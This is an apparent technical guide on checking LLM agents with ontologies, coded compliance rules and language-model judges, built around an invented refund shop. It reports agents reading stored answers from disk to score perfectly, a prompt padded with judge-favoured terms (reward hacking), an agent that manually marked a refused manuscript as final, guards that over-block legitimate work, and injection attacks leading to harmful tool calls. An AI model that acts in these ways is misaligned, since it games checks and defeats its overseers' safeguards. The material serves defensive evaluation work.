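Before using an ontology as a check, a builder can run it against data known to be good. The terms in the data that the ontology doesn't declare, and the rules that the data breaks, will predict many of the false alarms.

### Well-typed answers to the wrong question

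An ontology check compares a query with the ontology, not with the user's question, so it can pass a query that answers the wrong question. For example, a user asks who founded Dublin, and the agent writes a query for everyone born there. The query satisfies every rule because the ontology allows a person to have a birthplace and Dublin is a place, but it returns people born in Dublin instead of its founders.

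Most of the undetected errors were of this kind. Two annotators coded 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong relation or chain of relations, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. Checking types could have caught almost none of them, even with a perfect ontology. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the artificial faults that changed the meaning. The judge, which did read the question, caught all 41 of these faults that it assessed.

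The refund agent can make the same mistake. If a customer with two lamps on order asks for a refund on the broken one and the agent refunds the other, the payment is within the limit, the item is on regular sale and every term is valid. Only a comparison with the customer's message would reveal the error.

### Retries after a flag

The judge caught more errors, but acting on its flags made the answers worse overall. After each flag, the agent got one retry and a message explaining the flag.

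| Source of the flag | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers corrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 28 | 5 | +23 |
| Data-derived ontology | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Language-model judge | 40 | 83 | −43 |

The two main checks flagged similar numbers of correct answers, but the agents corrupted 1% of those the curated ontology had flagged, compared with roughly 18% of those the judge had flagged. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that agents can distinguish an undeclared term from a wrong answer but may change a correct answer when the judge argues that it is wrong.

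Formal checks can also mislead an agent. When agents retried answers flagged by Claude's first ontology with original names, they changed 24.2% of the correct answers to wrong ones and fixed only 11.4% of the wrong ones. The wording of the curated check's message made no detectable difference to accuracy. Naming the broken rule fixed more answers than simply asking the agent to check again, but it also corrupted more.

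Even the curated check had a net gain of only 23 answers, less than 1% of the 3,383 it could test. Most of its flags were false alarms, and a retry after a flag typically used about 66,000 tokens.

### Rules that set the standard

UniProt's ontology describes data that exists independently of it, so if correct data breaks a rule, the rule is wrong. A business rule such as an approval limit defines what is correct. Unapproved $640 refunds would not prove the shop's $500 limit wrong, however many there were, so the 16.8% false-alarm rate does not apply to such rules.

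Checks on business rules can work well. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the τ²-bench policies into rules that code applies before each tool call. The share of data changes that broke a rule, measured with a separate set of handwritten rules, fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. Task success did not fall significantly in either domain.

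The remaining errors arise mainly in translating a policy into rules. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but permits a change of cabin on the same flights. The coded rule blocked both, and the researchers found at least four wrongful refusals. The handwritten rules contained the same misreading, so their agreement with all 228 refusals in a replay of recorded airline runs does not show that the refusals were correct.

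Replaying successful recorded runs can expose a more serious error, an inverted rule. In a telecom policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

A faithful translation of one sentence can also conflict with the rest of the policy. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies policies that determine who may use which records. One sentence allows only the sales department to view invoices, but another rule lets auditors read them. A ban based on the first sentence alone would block the auditors.

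One of the researchers translated 23 explicit restrictions into bans, and 16 of the bans blocked at least one request that the full policy allowed. Three Claude models, working separately, made the same kind of error in 63 of 109 bans. In 97% of the wrongly blocked cases, a rule other than the one being translated allowed the request. Without a check, the four sets of bans would have blocked between 16% and 78% of all permitted requests, depending on the set and the policy.

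The researchers could find these errors because the policies also existed in formal versions that listed every permitted request. A shop with only a written policy has no such list, but it can test a new rule, such as the ban on refunding final-sale items, against past refunds that staff approved. If staff have always refunded faulty goods, including final-sale ones, the test will reveal the missing exception.

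### Missing evidence and proxies

Missing records cause false alarms under business rules too. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed stored agent runs against five rules that require approval before risky actions. The rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The stored runs contained no approvals, so the check could only detect that an action was of a risky type.

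A check can also lack access to the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested guards written in code that received only the arguments of each tool call. These guards could not verify the procedural requirements that make up about two thirds of the airline policy, such as whether the customer agreed to a booking. They also blocked many legitimate changes. The share of tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4.

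Checks also raise false alarms when they test something easier to test than the actual rule. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) simulated changes to a record after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. A check that blocked the action whenever the record's version number had changed stopped 80% of 1,600 harmless cases. A check of the actual safety conditions stopped none of them and allowed no unsafe action that its conditions covered, but it missed all five additional hazards outside those conditions.

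The number of blocked actions is little help in judging how often an ontology check misses harmful actions or blocks harmless ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guard that uses an ontology to stop risky tool calls, and reports 1,745 blocked decisions. Nobody labelled those calls as harmful or harmless, so there is no way to tell from the log how many of the blocks were false alarms.

### Violations across compliant steps

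Every step of a run can satisfy its own rule while the run as a whole breaks the policy. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, define this as a separate kind of failure. If *P*ᵢ is the rule for step *i*, *s*ᵢ is what the check sees at that step, and *P* is the policy for the whole run, then

$$P_i(s_i)=1 \ \text{for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad P(s_1,\ldots,s_n)=0$$

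Checking each step more accurately cannot catch the violation, because no step contains the evidence. The paper describes four types, most with examples from insurance.

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum violation | An agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. | Check the running total |
| Threshold laundering | Accounts with past losses above $250,000 need a manager's review. The check sees $210,000 and passes the account, and a later document adds $75,000. | Repeat the check on the final figure |
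| Authority creep | A case with three or more exceptions needs escalation. Intake finds four, and later steps dismiss three of them, each within its own authority. | Count again from the original evidence |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries drop facts, including that a past loss is still under investigation. The reviewer approves a case that the full file would have sent for referral. | Decide again from the original file |

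In the authority creep example, the violation appears only when the steps are combined, because dismissing any one of the four exceptions would still leave three, which is enough for escalation.

If the agent refunds the two chairs separately, each $320 payment conforms to the refund shape. Whether the two payments together break the policy depends on what the $500 limit covers. The shop's rule mentions only "a refund", so the shop has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment, each request or each customer per day. Code can then add up the right payments before it applies the limit.

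Checking the whole run can also fail. If an earlier step deleted an exception instead of marking it as dismissed, the check cannot count it. A customer with two accounts can stay below a limit on each. A language model that rechecks a judgment, such as whether a discrepancy is material, may repeat the original model's mistake. Kurady and colleagues illustrate the four types with constructed cases but do not measure how common they are.

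### Passes without a test

A check can also pass because none of its rules applied to anything, as the refund shape does for a run without refunds. This is called vacuity in formal verification, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces it to 2001 work by Ilan Beer and others.

Tesseract Academy's *Checking the knowledge graph your pipeline just built* (2026) found such a case in Semantica, an open-source program that turns documents into knowledge graphs. Semantica also generated SHACL shapes to test its output. But the shapes targeted classes under one web address, while the data used another, so no shape selected any data. The data broke every constraint in the file, but the validator reported that it conformed.

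A small typing error can make a validator pass data it never checked. In an example from the documentation of the database company Franz Inc., a user enters the name of the graph containing the shapes with the wrong capitalisation. The validator finds no shapes and reports that the data conforms. The only sign of the error is a line stating that it checked zero nodes.

A rule can also be vacuous because of the facts in the domain. Twelve of the 113 bans that the Claude models wrote for Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati matched no possible request. For example, one policy restricts what registered private receivers may do, but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. The 12 bans passed the researchers' test for wrongly blocked requests because they block nothing.

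In a live pipeline, a vacuous rule can let harmful actions through. Yu and colleagues found prohibitions that never fired because they checked for an argument called "recipient" in tools that had no such argument. In one set of tests on workplace messaging, 15 of 105 attacks led the agent to carry out a harmful call. None did after the researchers switched to a broader condition that could read the tools' actual arguments. However, the broader condition also blocked legitimate messages, so the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

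Sometimes the rules are sound but the checks don't run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software release gate that passed every build for about two weeks. In the recorded run, a database had not started properly, so only six of the gate's eight consistency checks ran, and neither of its two false-positive checks did. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and passed the build.

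Jeon's repair added a third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build. It also made the gate compare the number of completed checks with the expected number, calculated from the list of checks. The next build failed on the same six out of eight. Six of the eleven tests written for the new logic failed on the old code. Jeon recommends including a test in which every check fails to run, because a test in which everything works would never expose the fault.

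The refund check can count the refund calls in the log to get the expected number of refunds, and return "unknown" for any refund the shape did not select. In a W3C mailing list reply, Knublauch suggests naming a specific node as the shape's target when data must always be present. The validator then runs the shape even if that node is missing from the data, so a missing required field causes a violation instead of a pass.

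## Running the judge and the compliance check together

Anyone who builds a pipeline with both a quality judge and a compliance check has to decide which one tests each rule and which verdict counts when the two differ.

### Assigning the rules

Code should test every rule that can be decided from records. The quality judge should assess purely qualitative criteria, such as clarity and tone. Rules that need interpretation, such as a ban on promising refunds, should also go to a language model, but each in a separate call that includes the evidence for that rule.

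Many rules need to be split first. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that has three business days to report any material conflict of interest. Deciding what counts as material takes judgment, but code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps. If the firm gives the whole rule to code, the code may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice the misses. Having a judge handle the whole rule means paying for a model call to compare two dates.

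For the invented shop, with two criteria added for the text of the reply, the assignment could look like this.

| Rule or criterion | Tested by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 need approval | Code, before the payment | Payment request and approval log |
| No refunds for final-sale items | Code, before the payment | Order record |
| Store credit is not a refund | Code for the payment, a judge for the wording | Payment record and reply |
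| The reply promises only what the records support | A judge, one claim at a time | Reply and tool results |
| The reply is clear and polite | The quality judge | Request and reply |

A person should decide which conditions code can check and which need judgment. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions from six sources into these two groups. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance for US brokers, kappa fell to 0.20 to 0.50. On the rules of a working credit agent, all four models erred towards code, wrongly assigning it 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgment.

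Those last percentages come from only 24 conditions, and they are inflated because the reference labels counted mixed rules as judgment. Most of the models were also old, though a newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. Rhodes addresses agents that face too many outside rules for anyone to sort by hand. But a shop with three rules, or a hundred, can have someone sort them once per ontology version.

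One of the credit agent's rules shows how the sorting goes wrong. It forbids the agent from setting a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes this field, so although the rule looks like a simple lookup, code that reads the field would show only what the agent recorded. A compliance check should read records that the agent cannot write, such as the shop's approval log.

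### Separate graders with separate views

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, divide the work in a similar way to evaluate the language models inside telephone agents. Their benchmark has 490 simulated calls in seven languages, and three graders assess each call:

- Code checks whether the agent called the right tools, with the right values, in the right order.
- A scenario judge reads the agent's instructions, the transcript and the tool results, and decides questions such as whether the caller really gave consent.
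- A conversation judge rates how the call went without knowing what the task was.

The separation is meant to keep a fluent transcript from influencing the verdict on the tools, and knowledge of the intended outcome from influencing the rating of the conversation. The scenario judge receives the facts that the code established but not the code's verdicts, and it cannot change those facts.

Code also checks the judges' responses. Each applicable judgment must cite a message or tool event that exists in the record, and a claimed rule violation must include an exact quotation from the agent's instructions. If the scenario judge's response breaks these requirements, the judge gets one retry before the system discards the response. These checks exclude invented evidence, but the judge may still misread a real message.

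To test for misreading, the researchers built nine pairs of calls, with the two calls in each pair differing in one behaviour, and had the graders assess each call three times. The four pairs on tools and rules produced all 36 expected labels. In the other five pairs, all 15 ratings of the defective calls were as intended, and two of the 15 ratings of the clean calls were one point off. The researchers also read twelve rule violations that the scenario judge had reported outside its set criteria, and found them all justified. These tests are small, and nobody has yet compared the judges' ratings with those of people rating the calls blind.

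Three of the seven models had task scores within half a point of one another, but their conversation scores ranged from 36.3 to 54.2. The benchmark averages the two scores, which is reasonable for comparing models. In a release decision, however, averaging would let a high conversation score make up for a broken rule.

### Which verdict prevails

If either verifier could overrule the other's objection, a polite reply could pass even though it broke the approval rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, a system with a fixed order of authority. PROCTOR automatically rewrites the prompts of agents that mostly review contracts. One model drafts a change to a prompt. Code then checks the draft for faults such as too many edits or a changed output format, and a judging model, the Teacher, grades it only if the code finds none. Finally, PROCTOR applies the change and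 reruns the test cases.

If *S* is the current prompt and *p* the proposed change, *M* is 1 when the change passes every coded check, *T* is 1 when the Teacher approves it, and *R* is the pass rate on the test cases used for tuning. The acceptance rule is

$$\text{apply } p \text{ only if } M(p)=T(p)=1, \qquad \text{keep } p \text{ only if } R(S\oplus p)\geq R(S)$$

The Teacher can reject a change that the code has passed, but it cannot rescue one that the code has rejected.

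Wahi counts 13 changes that these gates rejected or reversed over about fifty rounds. Six of them had passed the coded checks and been approved by the Teacher, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are good evidence that a judge cannot tell from a prompt's text how the prompt will behave. They are weaker evidence about coded checks, which had also passed all six. The Teacher never reads a change that the code rejects, so the count cannot show how often the Teacher would have wrongly approved one.

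Some entries in the tally also show problems with the gates. The code rejected two changes for adding more than one example, although the drafting model's instructions allowed up to three. Another entry is a change that replaced a whole rubric with a placeholder. According to Wahi, only a human audit caught it at the time.

The better argument for this order is that the judge and the compliance check assess different things. A judge's approval of the $640 reply does not show whether the approval log has an entry. The agent's wording may also influence the judge, but it does not affect code that compares a payment with a log.

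This holds only when the coded rule is right. A breach of an approval limit should block the payment, but flags from an ontology that describes outside data, such as UniProt's, should carry less weight. In either case, if a rejection is mistaken, a person should be able to grant an exception or correct the rule. The judge may attach a note for that person but should not be able to lift the rejection.

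Running the compliance check first also saves money, but the saving is smaller when violations are rare, because most outputs in a live pipeline pass the check and go on to the judge anyway. In PROCTOR, the coded checks cost almost nothing, one grading by the Teacher takes on the order of ten thousand tokens, and a full run of the test cases takes tens of millions. Timing is the stronger reason to run the check first, since a check on a payment has to finish before the payment is made.

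### Tuning an agent against the judge

A judge's errors matter more once its score guides changes to the agent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score *J* of an output as its true quality *Q*, plus the judge's bias *B*, plus random noise *ε*:

$$J=Q+B+\varepsilon$$

When a team trains an agent for high scores, or picks the best-scoring of several drafts, it favours outputs with a high *B* as well as those with a high *Q*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a bias that adds the same amount to every output does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The harm comes from biases that favour some outputs over others, such as a preference for confident wording.

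During PROCTOR's development, for example, one revised prompt told the agent to fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Errors in the reference labels can do similar damage. A fault in the data pipeline had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, so the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as mistakes, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

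Repeated attempts have the same effect, but milder. Suppose a judge catches 40% of violations, and an agent submits up to three drafts that all break the same rule. If the judge's verdicts on the drafts are independent, the probability that at least one draft passes is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A team that tunes its agent should therefore keep some compliance tests out of the tuning, so that those tests measure something other than success with the judge.

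### How the errors combine

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of which contain a violation. The judge catches 40% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. The compliance check catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%. If their errors are independent and a flag from either counts, a violation escapes only when both miss it:

$$500\times(1-0.40)\times(1-0.80)=60$$

A correct output gets through only when neither flags it, so the number of false alarms is

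$$9{,}500\times(1-0.95\times 0.97)\approx 746$$

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Violations that escape | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 200 | 300 | 475 | 30% |
| Check alone | 400 | 100 | 285 | 58% |
| Either flag counts, independent errors | 440 | 60 | 746 | 37% |
| Either flag counts, judge catches nothing the check misses | 400 | 100 | 746 | 35% |
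| Both must flag, independent errors | 160 | 340 | 14 | 92% |

Adding the judge to the check catches 40 more violations but raises 461 more false alarms, or between 11 and 12 for each extra catch. In the fourth row, it adds the same false alarms and catches nothing new. At the other extreme, a judge with the same overall catch rate of 40% would let no violations escape if it caught every one the check missed. The figure to measure is therefore the judge's catch rate on the violations that the check misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that judges reviewing an agent's work help only if their errors differ from the agent's, and that the overlap should be measured directly.

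Ghafouri tested a rule-based checker and six judges on 416 faults planted in patient-record tasks. The checker caught 71% of the faults, the judges' majority vote caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

| Fault | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
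| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 70% | 35% |

For every type of fault except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught all the cases. The 3% that escaped both, about 12 faults, must therefore all be misreported values. If the two methods' errors were independent, we would expect about 12 of the 60 faults of that type to escape both. The combination worked well mainly because the two methods missed different types of fault. On misreported values, where both were weak, neither did much to make up for the other's misses.

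These figures are of little use for estimating how often the combination raises false alarms, because Ghafouri used only clean runs that the checker had already passed. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's explanation stated that a reported value contradicted the patient's record, which is another reason to let code draw the conclusion where it can.

Adding more judges would have been a poor substitute for the checker. Pooling all six raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt does not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the figure at 2.2 for its panel of nine.

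Which verifier is more precise also varies. The check is more precise in the invented case, but the judge was more precise in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026). There, a coded checker of molecular formulas caught 92% of the errors with a precision of 51%, while a judge caught 71% with a precision of 86%. The checker also returned the correct value, which a later step could use to repair the error.

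Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but can miss real errors. *HALLMARK* reports that a citation tool wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references when it flagged any reference missing from at least one database, and 5% when it flagged only those missing from every database. The stricter rule also missed real papers cited with false details, so the tool needed a separate test for contradictions. A quality judge and a compliance check mostly test different things, so requiring both flags would discard nearly everything that only one of them can detect.

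### What to do with a flag

A pipeline can block a flagged output, return it to the agent, pass it to a person, or release it with a note for later review.

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The violation goes no further | The customer waits for a correct answer |
| Retry | The agent may repair the fault, or repeat it in other words | The agent may spoil a correct answer |
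| Escalate | A person decides | A person spends time on nothing |
| Annotate | The violation reaches the customer, but the team learns of it | Somebody reads an unnecessary note |

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking with a chance to retry in a hospital simulation. Six agents wrote summaries and status entries from invented patient files, some of which contained a misleading document. Eleven coded rules checked each entry before the system saved it. In a further condition, a language model also reviewed entries that passed the rules. A blocked entry went back to the agent with a reason, and the agent could revise it up to twice.

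Without these safeguards, 19.4% of the runs contained a serious error, such as a finding recorded on the wrong side of the body. The rate was 16.7% with the rules alone and 13.2% with the rules and the model together. The first drop might be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The second drop is better supported, although the researchers regard these pooled figures as exploratory.

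Only 32% of the blocks in the combined condition were justified, close to the 37% in the invented case. The share of tasks completed correctly did not fall detectably, since the agents could usually get past a mistaken block by revising their work. In one run, though, four unnecessary blocks kept an agent from saving its summary. About half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected every claim whose type had no test.

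Justified blocks did not always help either. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, for example because the agent removed the claim that was blocked but resubmitted the other misleading content. A retried output therefore needs the full set of checks again. The agent may also learn what the judge accepts rather than what the rule requires, which is partly why Wahi limits the agent to three attempts in PROCTOR.

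Retrying an answer only because an imprecise judge flagged it looks unwise. In the study by Orzechowski and colleagues, such retries corrupted more answers than they fixed. Annotating the answer with the flag suits such a judge better. Amazon's formal-logic checks work this way. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, they return findings without blocking anything themselves, leaving the application to serve the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

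In the invented case, flags from the two verifiers can call for different actions. Escalating every flag would send 1,186 outputs to staff, about 99 hours of work at five minutes each. The shop could instead hold only the 685 outputs that the check flags, more than half of which are real violations. Of the 501 that the judge alone flags, only about 40 are real, so a note and a review of a sample may be enough. If those 40 could do serious harm, the shop would have to review all 501 or write a better test for such violations.

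### A platform that removed its verdicts

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) concludes that checks after a run should not determine what happens to it. The paper describes AFS, a platform for scientific agents that work on a project for days. An earlier version had a layer that tested each run when it finished and stopped it if a check failed. In 324 transcripts, the team found 87 sequences in which a check had failed. The agents later corrected 11, and the other 76 never passed again. The component that writes manuscripts never completed in 17 runs under this layer.

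The team gives three reasons. Some checks read a report that the tested component had written about itself, so they showed only whether the component had reported a pass. Others turned a judgment into a number, such as a minimum of five citations. An agent could meet that minimum by scattering references, while a short paper with three good ones would fail. Some checks also ran too late, such as a test of whether a dangerous command had authorisation, which is of little use once the command has run.

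The platform kept the checks but now passes their findings to a reviewing model. In that model's assessment, a single critical finding outweighs a good average. The platform now enforces its guarantees earlier. For example, an experiment cannot start without a fixed plan, and an agent cannot save a document that it has falsely marked as final. The second rule responds to an incident in which an agent was refused permission to finalise a manuscript, then added the mark by hand and saved it again.

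The figures come from the team's own projects, and the paper does not report how runs performed after the change. A high share of permanent failures could also mean many runs could not have been fixed. Still, the case does not contradict PROCTOR's order of authority. PROCTOR's coded checks act before a change takes effect and return a reason the drafting model can use, whereas the AFS layer judged finished work. For the refund agent, both cases support a hard stop at the payment tool.

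### Testing the two together

The published accuracy of the judge and the compliance check doesn't carry over to another pipeline's rules, so the builder has to test both on that pipeline, starting with real runs that people have confirmed as compliant.

1. **Seed one violation per rule.** Copy a clean run, break a single rule in the copy, and keep everything else consistent. When Ghafouri changed a dose that the final answer mentioned, the answer changed too, so that a stray mismatch would not give the fault away. Use several runs for each rule. Even if a verifier catches all 20 seeded violations of a rule, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
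2. **Add controls that break no rule.** Some should be compliant but badly written, to show whether poor style costs an output its compliance verdict. Others should contain harmless edits. Ghafouri reordered the fields in a request or added a trailing zero to a number.
3. **Submit every run separately to both verifiers,** including the runs that the check rejects. In production the judge may never receive those, but the test needs its verdict to measure the overlap.
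4. **Log what each verifier received,** along with its verdict, its reason, and the versions of the model, prompt and ontology. If a verifier misses a violation, the log shows whether the evidence was absent or misread.
5. **Count the results for each rule.** Record how many violations both verifiers caught, only one caught, and neither caught, with the false alarms on the controls. Paired discrimination shows whether the flags respond to the faults.

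For the $640 refund, a minimal set would be the following.

| Test run | Compliance check should | Quality judge should |
|---|---|---|
| Approved refund, clear reply | Pass | Pass |
| The same run without the approval | Flag | Pass, if no criterion covers approvals |
| Approved refund, curt and muddled reply | Pass | Flag |
| Approved refund, fields of the payment request reordered | Pass | Pass |

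If an optimiser tunes the agent, it must not have access to the test cases. In early runs of Wahi's contract suite, agents found stored answers on disk and scored 100%, but they scored 68.1% without file access. Wahi now includes a case that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

The builder should repeat the whole test after any change to a model, a prompt, a tool or the ontology. Some verdicts will change by chance (Ghafouri's judges gave the same verdict in 93.4% of repeated cases), so it helps to run the old version twice to see how many verdicts differ without any change. A changed rule also needs new cases. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $500 to $400, the unapproved $640 refund breaks the rule under either version. Only an unapproved refund between the two limits, such as $450, will show whether the check uses the new one.
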